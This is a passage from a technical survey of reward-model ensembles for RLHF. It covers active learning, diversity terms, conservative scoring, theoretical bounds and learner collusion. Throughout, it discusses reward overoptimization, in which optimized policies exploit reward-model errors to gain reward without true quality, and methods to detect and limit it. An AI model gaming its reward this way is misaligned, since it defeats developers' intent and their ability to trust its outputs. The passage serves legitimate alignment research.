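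Their first test was active learning, in which the ensemble chooses which comparisons people should label. At each step, the program picked one of 16 random comparisons, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison on which the members disagreed most. Another picked a member at random and used its highest predicted reward to choose. A third picked the comparison whose outcome seemed least certain, without using disagreement. Over five runs, none of the three rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

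The task left little room for improvement. A model of this size trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons agreed with the human labels only 62 percent of the time. The program also could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, not write more informative ones. Still, the result was surprising because an earlier team had used a similar disagreement rule on simulated robots and Atari games and needed fewer labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

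In their second test, Gleave and Irving checked whether the ensemble's error was larger where its members disagreed more. They trained an "oracle" model on the full dataset, used it to label a subset, and trained the ensemble on that subset. Because they knew the oracle's probabilities exactly, they could compute the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at best about 13 percent of the variation in error. Bootstrapping helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The ensemble estimated epistemic uncertainty poorly, but it estimated total uncertainty reasonably well, since its averaged predictions were well calibrated.

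They extrapolate from these figures to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. This seems optimistic. If members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their variance is typically off by 100 percent with three members and by about 22 percent with 42. Most of the noise from having few members is therefore gone by 42, but the correlation is still low.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the members are too alike, however. Even an ideal ensemble would have a correlation well below 1, because its spread predicts the typical size of an error and individual errors vary around that. If the errors were normal with exactly the variance the ensemble reports, and that variance typically differed between comparisons by a factor of two and a half, the rank correlation would be only about 0.4. Gleave and Irving only suspect that their ensemble lacks diversity. They did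 not compare it with one built from separately pretrained models, and they warn that the choice of dataset may have affected the results. They also did not optimize a policy, so the correlation applies to ordinary summaries and not to the unusual responses that strong optimization finds.

### Fine-tuned ensembles that do disagree

Later results make the simplest version of this diagnosis hard to defend. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on a shared foundation and tested them on the chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The models disagreed about the same responses, which the paper attributes to real differences in the preferences they had learned. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that members fine-tuned with small add-on matrices reach diverse solutions without any term that pushes them apart. Its ensembles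 matched or beat ordinary ones in accuracy and were better calibrated, though most of the tasks were far from reward modelling.

Active learning has also worked with pretrained language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) found that choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty reduced the number of labels BERT needed on a text-classification task, while choosing by total uncertainty did not match the baseline. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reached high performance with far fewer human comparisons by choosing pairs of responses according to a reward model's uncertainty.

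Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They put 100 small networks, or heads, on top of one nine-billion-parameter language model. Each head has a trainable part and a fixed part with random weights, called a prior network, and adds both outputs to the main score. The trainable part learns to compensate for the random one only where there are comparisons, so the heads tend to keep their random differences elsewhere. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and collected a judgment on the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the heads. A larger reward model, standing in for people, made these judgments. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched conventional training on 200,000.

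Part of that tenfold saving came from updating the reward model and policy continuously as labels arrived, which Asghari and colleagues did in addition to using uncertainty estimates. But a version with the continuous updates and without the uncertainty estimates performed worse, so heads on one pretrained model can disagree usefully, at least for choosing what to label. The heads still share a single embedding, so the problem of the two biographies remains, although continuously training the underlying model on new comparisons could gradually separate the two.

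A narrower claim still stands, which is that new final layers and resampled data may not be enough, and developers may have to build differences in. Prior networks build in differences in function space, with no kernel and no communication between members, so they are a natural alternative to repulsion. Bootstrapping may also matter more in other settings. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of policies rather than reward models, found that bootstrapping was essential for diversity and that larger add-on matrices also helped.

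### A diversity term for reward models

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published test of trained diversity in language reward models. Each ensemble member uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where A is r × d, B is d × r, and r is much smaller than d. A starts with random entries and B with zeros. Each member has its own A and B, and the whole ensemble trains parameters equal to 1.25 percent of a seven-billion-parameter model.

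Zhai and colleagues observed that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates and, like Gleave and Irving, put this down to a lack of diversity. Their remedy was to stack the A matrices of all N members into one tall matrix with N·r rows and to reward it for having rows that point in different directions. Training maximizes

Σ log σ( r̄(x, y_c) − r̄(x, y_r) ) + λ · ‖A‖∗ / ‖A‖_F,

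where r̄ is the members' average score, the sum runs over comparisons, and the second term is averaged over the matrices that LoRA adapts. The nuclear norm ‖A‖∗ is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches inputs in each of its main directions. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing by it keeps training from raising the term simply by enlarging the weights. With two members of one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41, its maximum, if one is (1, 0) and the other (0, 1).

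To train the policy, they subtract β₂(u − ū) from the average score, where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores for a response and ū is the average of u over the responses seen so far. A separate term penalizes KL divergence from the original model. They argue that the KL penalty alone does little to discourage bad responses that the policy rarely produces. If a response's probability has fallen from 10⁻⁵ under the original model to 10⁻⁶, the log ratio in the usual penalty is −2.3, so subtracting the penalty raises the response's reward. The penalty on members' disagreement is supposed to lower the reward for such responses.

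This is weight-space diversity. The term depends only on A, so two members with perpendicular rows in A can still give identical scores. Suppose one member scores responses by how confident they sound and the other by how detailed they are. If confident responses in the comparisons are always detailed, the members agree on all of them. They would start to disagree when the policy learned to write confident responses with no detail, and a developer would want that disagreement. But the term would be just as large if B stayed at zero for both members, in which case neither correction would have any effect.

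The term may also do little to make the rows more different than they were at the start, though it can keep them from lining up during training. Five members with r = 8 give 40 rows. In Llama2-7B, the larger model they used, each row applied to the main internal state has 4,096 entries, and 40 random rows of that length are almost perpendicular. By a standard estimate for random matrices, the ratio is about 99.9 percent of its maximum before training begins.

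The first part of the objective scores only the members' average, so it also lets one member offset another's error. Suppose two members both score the chosen response one point above the rejected one. The average margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If the margins are instead 5 and −3, the average and the loss are the same, although the second member now prefers the wrong response. Training each member separately would penalize that member heavily. Some of the ensemble's disagreement could therefore come from members offsetting one another on comparisons they have already seen. Joint training can also do other damage in large networks.

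### Results on two tasks

Zhai and colleagues used five-member ensembles in both tasks. In the first, summarizing Reddit posts, the reward model was an OPT model with about 350 million parameters, the policy had 1.3 billion, and a gold model with six billion relabelled the comparisons. In the second, answering questions helpfully, the reward model and policy were both Llama2-7B, and the training labels came from humans rather than the gold model. That gold model had three billion parameters, fewer than the reward model or the policy, but they chose it because it had learned from more data than the reward model.

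| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Single model, all weights | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | Plain LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Single model, all weights | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | Plain LoRA ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama2-7B | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

On the small model, the diversity term had no measurable effect. On Llama2-7B, it added one percentage point of accuracy on top of the 2.5 points gained from the plain ensemble. The comparison has no error bars, and one point is about the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 2,000 test pairs.

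The calibration errors are oddly large. A model that ranked 70 percent of pairs correctly and gave each a probability of 50 percent would have an error of 0.20, less than half of any value in the table. The cause may be how Zhai and colleagues calculated the error. They grouped pairs by the difference between the two rewards. If that difference was the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, nearly every group contains either only correct rankings or only wrong ones, and the error doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. They also rescaled the rewards so that the largest difference in the test data corresponded to 99 percent confidence, which makes the result depend on one extreme pair. The drop from 0.496 to 0.485 is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates improved.

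The curves of uncertainty against KL divergence are more relevant to overoptimization. Zhai and colleagues optimized one policy against the plain ensemble and another against the diverse one, without penalizing uncertainty, and tracked how much each ensemble's members disagreed. In the plain ensemble, disagreement rose quickly as KL divergence went from 0 to 50. The researchers argue that this made good responses hard to distinguish from those of overoptimized policies, which appeared at a KL divergence of about 50 to 100. In the diverse ensemble, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range.

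A gradual rise in disagreement is a better basis for a penalty. But the plain members were not too alike in this test, since they disagreed early and strongly. Their disagreement was a poor guide to where overoptimization began. The two policies also produced different responses, so the curves reflect both what each policy wrote and how each ensemble judged it. Scoring one fixed set of responses with both ensembles would have separated these effects.

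### The missing comparison

On the summarization task, over four seeds, a policy optimized against the diverse ensemble's average score was still clearly overoptimized. When Zhai and colleagues added the uncertainty penalty, the decline in gold reward disappeared. Diversity was therefore not enough without the penalty, but their experiments don't address whether the penalty needed diverse members.

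| Reward model | Policy trained without the penalty | Policy trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Yes, as the baseline | Not possible, since there is no disagreement |
| Plain LoRA ensemble | Yes, for the uncertainty curves | No |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble | Yes, overoptimized | Yes, not overoptimized |

*UP-RLHF* (Zhai, 2024) ends by comparing its full method with a single reward model on both tasks. The full method reached a much higher gold reward, but it differs from the baseline in four ways: it adds an ensemble, a diversity term and an uncertainty penalty, and it reworks the KL term. The run that would isolate the effect of diversity is the one marked "No". That run matters because Coste and colleagues had already reduced overoptimization by penalizing disagreement in an ensemble with no diversity term. It looks feasible, since Zhai published the code in November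 2024.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, come closest to filling the gap, though with other models and data. They cite the diverse ensembles but train plain three-member LoRA ensembles, and their baselines include penalties on disagreement between members. They scored the results with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the variance penalty raised the average score for helpfulness from 0.64 to 0.73 and for harmlessness from 0.74 to 0.80. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it lowered helpfulness from 0.62 to 0.56 and left harmlessness almost unchanged. A second penalty, based on a lower confidence bound, improved only one of the four scores.

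The penalty may have failed for the smaller models because their ensemble members were too alike, but Sun and colleagues ran no diverse ensemble to test this. Their method chose responses for GPT-4 to relabel using the members' disagreement and a measure of each response's influence on training, and it beat every baseline. It did worse when they removed the disagreement criterion, so disagreement in a plain ensemble contained some useful information.

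### No direct test of repulsion

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains language reward models with function-space repulsion, with or without then optimizing a policy against them. Zhai and colleagues push the members' weights apart instead. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, get more varied members by pretraining them separately, and Asghari and colleagues do so by using fixed random networks.

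Most other work takes the ensemble's disagreement as given and looks for ways to use it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists penalizing uncertain rewards, selecting comparisons to label, and rewarding a policy for finding responses on which members disagree. Its own method sets up a game in which one player looks for responses that the ensemble scores inconsistently and the other learns to avoid being exploited that way. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another does not, but its reward models differ only in their random seeds or shares of the data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes replacing the single score with a distribution over scores.

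*Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dia, 2026) adds repulsion to the policy in RLHF and leaves the reward unchanged. It uses SVGD on a language model made of many specialist subnetworks, called experts, and pushes apart experts that seldom work on the same input, to keep the policy from settling on a few kinds of response. The model gained 179 rating points on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and used 32 percent fewer tokens on competition mathematics. The kernel, which Dia calls functional, compares the main output direction of each expert's weight matrix, so the repulsion doesn't act on the scores or answers that the experts produce for particular inputs.

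## The view that independent training and conservative scoring are enough

The best evidence that a reward ensemble needs no diversity term comes from Coste and colleagues, who trained members without one, varying only the random seed, and found that conservative scoring still removed much or all of the overoptimization. On this view, training the same reward model several times already produces models with different mistakes, and taking the minimum score or subtracting the variance stops a policy from exploiting any one model's mistakes. Repulsion would then add computation and another setting to tune, for little benefit.

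### Five seeds and a gold model

Coste and colleagues worked in 2023 with small open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main reward models had 44 million and the gold model had 7 billion. The policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25 percent of these labels flipped at random, because human annotators often agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. All five ensemble members trained on all the comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

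This ensemble worked, although it should have failed if fine-tuned members are too alike. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each member separately, some members led to overoptimization and others did not. Accuracy on held-out data didn't predict which members would, and the one with the highest validation loss was among those that did not. A developer therefore can't pick out the safe model beforehand, but taking the minimum score doesn't require that, because only one member has to give the bad response a low score.

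The best-of-n test went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. At that point all three scoring rules, including the plain mean, beat the average single reward model. The gain in gold score was about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimized, but the minimum and the variance rule did not.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the policy ended up with a much lower gold score. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, with noisy labels and the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed near their best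 level.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the members' disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20 percent when it maximized the variance rule with λ = 0.1. So the policy moved toward responses on which the members disagreed unless the objective penalized disagreement. This is the first of the three links that repulsion is meant to secure, and it held here without repulsion.

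Adding members soon stopped helping. Four were noticeably better than three, but five were seldom much better than four.

### How much the scoring rule adds

The gain could come from averaging five models, which gives a more accurate reward, from conservative scoring, which penalizes the errors that remain in the average, or from both. Coste and colleagues report win rates that help to separate the two effects. These measure how often the gold model scored the ensemble policy's response higher than that of a policy optimized against a single member, with 25 percent label noise.

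| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n with the larger models, averaging produced almost all of the gain. In PPO, the variance rule added seven or eight points, and with the smallest models the mean was hardly better than a single reward model. Win rates varied by one to three and a half points depending on which single model was the opponent, so the PPO differences are probably real, but the 1.5-point difference in best-of-n may not be.

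Two other experiments found no advantage for conservative scoring over averaging. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used three-member ensembles to train a seven-billion-parameter policy. Ensembles consistently beat a single reward model, as judged by GPT-4, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared six rules for combining scores from five reward models, built by several developers. On school mathematics problems, none of the rules clearly selected better answers than the mean.

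Mild optimization may explain both results. Best-of-n went up to 200 responses in the first experiment and 32 in the second, which correspond to KL divergences from the initial policy of about 4.3 and 2.5 nats. A penalty on disagreement has little to correct until the policy has moved far enough to find responses that only some ensemble members overrate. The second experiment was also a weak test, because the policy solved only 3 percent of the problems.

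### Sharing the encoder

An independently trained ensemble takes more time and memory than a single reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and 4.04 times as long to score a batch. Every member also has to be in memory during PPO, and Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with three separate seven-billion-parameter reward models.

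In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that needs less compute. Three linear heads share one language model as their encoder, and the policy maximizes the lowest of their scores. The encoder and policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the label noise was 25 percent. Over three seeds, gold reward rose and then fell, as usual, with a single reward model, while the three heads performed about as well as three full reward models.

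They kept to three heads, saying that Coste and colleagues had found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues found four members noticeably better than three. They also say that Gleave and Irving's ensemble, whose disagreement was a poor guide to error, had a shared encoder. But Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the entire network for each member, so sharing can't explain their result.

Ahmed and colleagues compared gold reward, so their results don't show how much diversity the members lost by sharing an encoder. Zhang and colleagues worried that sharing would "considerably limit the diversity" of the members, so they also tried giving each one its own LoRA adapter. In best-of-n, the adapters matched fully separate models and beat the linear heads. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, PPO with the adapters scored 4.35 and PPO with the linear heads scored 4.20. The standard errors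 were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance.

The mathematics of linear heads suggests that the loss of diversity can be severe. Suppose the encoder is frozen, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which trains ten heads with 20,480 parameters in total on top of a two-billion-parameter model. Head i gives the score wᵢ · z, where z is the embedding, so the Bradley–Terry loss is the same convex function of the weights for every head. Long enough training takes all the heads to the same minimum, except in directions that the comparisons don't constrain.

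One such direction is what the embeddings of all responses to a prompt share. It cancels in z_c − z_r, the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, so training never corrects the random starting weights there. Those weights make the heads' scores differ by constant offsets, which look like disagreement but don't affect the ranking.

This kind of pattern appears in measurements by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models under identical conditions and used them to score the response pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, first for the preferred response's score and then for the difference between the two responses' scores, in which constant offsets cancel.

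| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the models' deviations on the two responses were independent and equally large, the right-hand figures would be twice the left-hand ones. On reasoning, the right-hand figure is about a fiftieth of the left-hand one, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement comes from offsets between the models. When these offsets are much larger than the real disagreements, conservative scoring by the minimum keeps returning the score of the same low-scoring member, and the ensemble works like a single reward model.

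Different seeds did produce real disagreement on chat prompts, so the problem depends on the kind of prompt. *RewardUQ* addresses it with two penalties for small networks on a shared embedding. One draws scores toward a common zero, and the other penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting weights, which preserves some of the initial differences between heads.

Some loss of diversity may be acceptable. *NeuroTrails* (2025) studied networks outside reward modelling that share their early layers and then split into separate heads. Disagreement grew as the heads took up more of the network, but the most accurate version had a disagreement score of 14.6, below the 15.4 of a full ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded one copy of a small language model for making predictions unlike those of another copy. In one comparison this raised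 the spread 2.74-fold, but the copies became worse predictors, most of the benefit to the ensemble disappeared, and the loss of their averaged prediction rose slightly. Neither experiment optimized a policy. For that purpose, a slightly less accurate ensemble might still be worth having if its disagreement gave better warning of errors.

### A theorem about averaging

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, provide a mathematical reason to expect averaging to help. They start from the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty, which has a known form:

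π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting policy, β the weight of the penalty and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An error in the reward enters through the exponent. With β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable relative to a response that it scores correctly.

Let J(r) be the average true reward of the policy optimized for r, and let r* be the true reward. For a learned reward r̃, they prove that

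|J(r*) − J(r̃)| ≤ (W/β) · s · ‖r̃ − r*‖.

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward and ‖r̃ − r*‖ is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward, both measured on responses from the starting policy. W is an upper bound on how many times more probable the optimization can make any response. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most e^(2B/β).

Now let r̃ be the average of k reward models. The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws from the same distribution of training runs, and that for every response the average over that distribution is the true reward. The squared error of the ensemble's average is then a sum of k² products of members' errors, divided by k². The products of two different members' errors average to zero, which leaves k squared errors. If a single model has a mean squared error of σ², the ensemble has σ²/k, and the expected loss of true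 reward is at most

(W/β) · s · σ/√k.

The bound for an ensemble of four is half the bound for one model, and the bound for sixteen is a quarter of it. Going from four members to five lowers the bound by only about 11 percent, which is at least compatible with the levelling-off that Coste and colleagues saw.

The constant in front is a serious limitation. With rewards between −1 and 1 and s and σ both 0.5, the bound at β = 1 is 1.85 for one model and 0.83 for five. At β = 0.1, W alone can be nearly 500 million. True reward can't fall by more than 2 on this scale, but the ensemble would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ members to bring the bound below 2. The bound covers the worst case, so the real loss may be far smaller, but the theorem offers no useful guarantee under strong optimization. It also applies only to mean scoring, the one rule that still led to overoptimization in the best-of-n test with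 noisy labels. The paper's experiments concern its other results and don't include an ensemble.

The result would not hold if the members shared a bias, because it assumes that they are independent and right on average. Independence is the easier assumption to meet, because runs with different seeds are independent draws once the data and the pretrained model are fixed. But if the pretrained model or the comparisons push every run in the same direction, averaging more members converges on the shared mistake, and the policy becomes optimal for the wrong reward. For example, if half of each member's squared error is common to all of them, averaging five members reduces the squared error by 40 percent, and no number of members reduces it by more than 50 percent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption that members are right on average and leave systematic bias to future work.

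They also describe a case in which the comparisons can't correct such a bias. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding any amount M to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting it from every refusal leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because M cancels within each pair, so more comparisons of the same kind don't help. Averaging will reduce the error if random seeds determine the gap between the two groups, because the members will then differ. But if the shared pretrained model determines the gap, all the members will share the error. Function-space repulsion is meant to make members disagree about gaps like this one, which independent training doesn't guarantee.

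### How much of the error was noise

The main objection to the favourable experiments is that the reward models' errors may have been mostly noise, which any averaging would reduce. Coste and colleagues randomly flipped 25 percent of the gold model's labels, and Ahmed and colleagues trained on a dataset with 25 percent label noise. Random flips don't depend on what the response says, so they don't teach the ensemble members a consistent wrong preference. They mostly cause overfitting, and how each member overfits depends partly on its seed.

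Several details fit this reading. When Coste and colleagues added label noise, the best-of-n gain more than doubled and the members' disagreement started much higher. They report that without noise, best-of-n overoptimization was hard to observe even with 12,500 responses. The 30 percent gain with clean labels may therefore come more from a more accurate reward than from protection against overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues found that three full reward models prevented overoptimization when each had trained for three passes over the data, but not when each had trained for only one. Extra passes give each model more chance to memorize wrong labels, so some of the useful disagreement may have come from memorized noise. Neither group tested that explanation.

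Human labels are noisy too, so defenders can rightly reply that removing noise is valuable. But people's mistakes are not random flips. If hurried annotators tend to choose the longer answer, every ensemble member learns to reward length, and training with different seeds does not correct this. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human labels, got less favourable results.

The small size of the models is a lesser worry, because the gains persisted when Coste and colleagues raised the reward models from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues saw benefits at 7 billion. But these results don't show what happens when a much stronger policy is optimized against the ensemble.

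*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) measured accuracy against the correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instead of using a gold model. The reward was the average log-probability with which four language models from different developers answered "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Averaging was not enough to prevent overoptimization, even though these evaluators differed far more than five seeds of one model do. However, one of the four was the policy itself, and the experiment did not include minimum scoring or a variance penalty.

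The sample responses that Coste and colleagues published contain a small example of an error that conservative scoring missed. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policies trained or selected with ensembles mostly named the right one, and they did not repeat themselves endlessly, as the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model did. But five answers gave different distances to that airport, 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters may not have learned the distance. The reward models could still have given higher scores to answers that left it out, but every scoring rule led to an answer with an invented figure.

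## The view that training for diversity harms large networks

Researchers usually train ensemble members to differ because some errors, like the invented distances to the Seattle airport, escape every scoring rule. They have done this since the 1990s, but with large networks it has often made the ensemble less accurate. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so the results may not fully carry over to reward models.

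### The ambiguity decomposition

The case for diversity starts from an identity published by Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Suppose k members predict a number whose true value is y. Member j predicts fⱼ, and f̄ is the average prediction. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of fⱼ − f̄, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

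(f̄ − y)² = (1/k) Σ (fⱼ − y)² − (1/k) Σ (fⱼ − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. If two members predict 2 and 6 and the truth is 3, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their mean prediction is 4 and their spread is also 4, so the ensemble's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (4 − 3)² = 1.

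More spread doesn't reduce the ensemble's error if the members' average error rises by the same amount. If the two predictions move to 0 and 8, the spread rises from 4 to 16, the average error rises from 5 to 17, and the ensemble's error is still 1.

The spread doesn't depend on y, so one can measure it on unlabelled data. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their spread, whatever the true value is. This gives some support to conservative scoring. Response B in the earlier example, which one member badly overrated, had a variance of 3.83. If the members score on a common scale with a common zero, their squared errors on B must average at least 3.83. A small spread doesn't imply a small error, however, since the members nearly agreed on response C and were all wrong.

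*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition from squared error to many other losses, including ones used for classification.

### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao turned this idea into a training method in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). The members train at the same time, and each one minimizes its own error plus a penalty for deviating from the average in the same direction as the others:

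(fᵢ − y)² + λ (fᵢ − f̄) Σ_{j≠i} (fⱼ − f̄).

All the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the sum over the other members is −(fᵢ − f̄), and the loss simplifies to

(fᵢ − y)² − λ (fᵢ − f̄)².

Averaged over the members, this loss is their average error minus λ times their spread. At λ = 0, the members train independently. At λ = 1, it equals the right-hand side of the ambiguity decomposition, so the members together minimize the error of their average.

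A toy case shows why this can help small networks. Suppose the target is a staircase with three equally wide steps at heights 0, 1 and 2, and each network is so small that it can represent only one jump between two levels. Trained alone, a network does best by merging two of the steps, for example into 0, 1.5, 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.17. Two independently trained networks may both find that solution, and then averaging them does not reduce the error. With λ = 1, one network can learn 0, 2, 2 and the other 0, 0, 2. Each has a higher error of 0.33, but their average is exactly 0, 1, 2.

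A network large enough to fit the whole staircase gains nothing this way and may be harmed. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* points out that with λ = 1 the whole ensemble trains as a single machine that minimizes squared error without regularization, which explains why the method tends to fit noise in the training data. However, *Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) reports that a variant with finer control over the trade-off beat standard ensemble methods on several public regression and classification datasets.

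### Learner collusion

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, tested the λ = 1 case, known as joint training, on modern networks. On ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, the averaged predictions of jointly trained ensembles were less accurate than those of independently trained ones for all eight network designs tested, even though joint training optimizes the average directly. The gap ranged from 4.2 percentage points for three ResNet-34 networks (68.9 against 73.1 percent) to 13.6 points for five SqueezeNets (42.7 against 56.3 percent).

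Their explanation is an effect they call learner collusion. Suppose an ensemble is trained with squared error, all members have learned the same prediction f, and each then adds its own offset cⱼ, with the offsets summing to zero. The members' average error and their spread both rise by the average of cⱼ², but the average prediction doesn't change, so neither does the joint loss. Independent training would remove the offsets because each one makes its own member worse, but joint training doesn't penalize them.

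For example, if two members both predict 3.0 when the true value is 3.2, the ensemble's squared error is 0.04. If their predictions shift to 13 and −7, the members' average squared error rises to 100.04 and their variance to 100, but the ensemble's squared error is still 0.04. The ensemble is now very diverse by the usual measure, but its two members together provide no more information than one.

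That the loss permits offsets doesn't explain why training produces them. Jeffares and colleagues offer a partial answer by mixing the two kinds of training:

(1 − β) × (members' average loss) + β × (loss of the average).

For squared error, β plays the role of λ. They show that the mixture is equivalent to training each member separately on a shifted target, y − α(f̄ − y), where β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². The shift moves each member's target past the true value to offset the ensemble's current error. It equals the size of that error at β = 0.75, is nine times as large at β = 0.99, and grows without limit as β approaches 1. Above 1 the loss has no minimum, because two members at y + t and y − t have a loss of (1 − β)t², which keeps falling as they move apart.

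Averaging reduces overfitting mainly because independently trained networks overfit in partly different ways. If the members of an ensemble are really one prediction plus offsets, averaging them does little to reduce overfitting. On two image datasets, the jointly trained ensembles had a clearly larger gap between training loss and test loss.

Jeffares and colleagues tested for collusion directly on four tabular datasets, using ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks. As β approached 1, the spread rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of the spread. Randomly deleting 20 to 60 percent of the members after training did serious damage near β = 1 and very little elsewhere, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling one another. Because these networks were small, collusion is not limited to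 large networks.

The harm usually appeared only as β approached 1, and for one simple type of image network, test loss was lowest at an intermediate value. On one of the tabular datasets, where a single feature held almost all the useful information, the spread grew enormously but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by randomly leaving out members in each training batch. This reduced the spread, but each member saw less data and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit.

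### Whether reward ensembles can collude

The diverse LoRA ensemble of Zhai and colleagues may have this problem, because its ranking loss also acts only on the members' average score (β = 1 in the terms used above). Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training of image classifiers also did badly when they averaged scores.

The two members in the earlier example had margins of 5 and −3 between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss of their average margin is 0.31, but the average of their separate losses is 1.53. The difference of 1.21 counts as diversity, although it exists only because the second member scores the rejected response higher. Training the members separately would push the second member's margin upward about 140 times as hard as the first's, whereas training on the loss of the average margin pushes both equally.

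The ensemble's structure allows collusion, but it's unclear whether collusion happened. The ensemble was more accurate than a single reward model, which is evidence against severe collusion, and LoRA corrections may be too limited for members to drift far. The diversity term also acts on weights and doesn't directly reward offsets in the scores. A developer could test for collusion by measuring each member's accuracy separately, or by removing one or two members and measuring how much the ensemble's accuracy drops.

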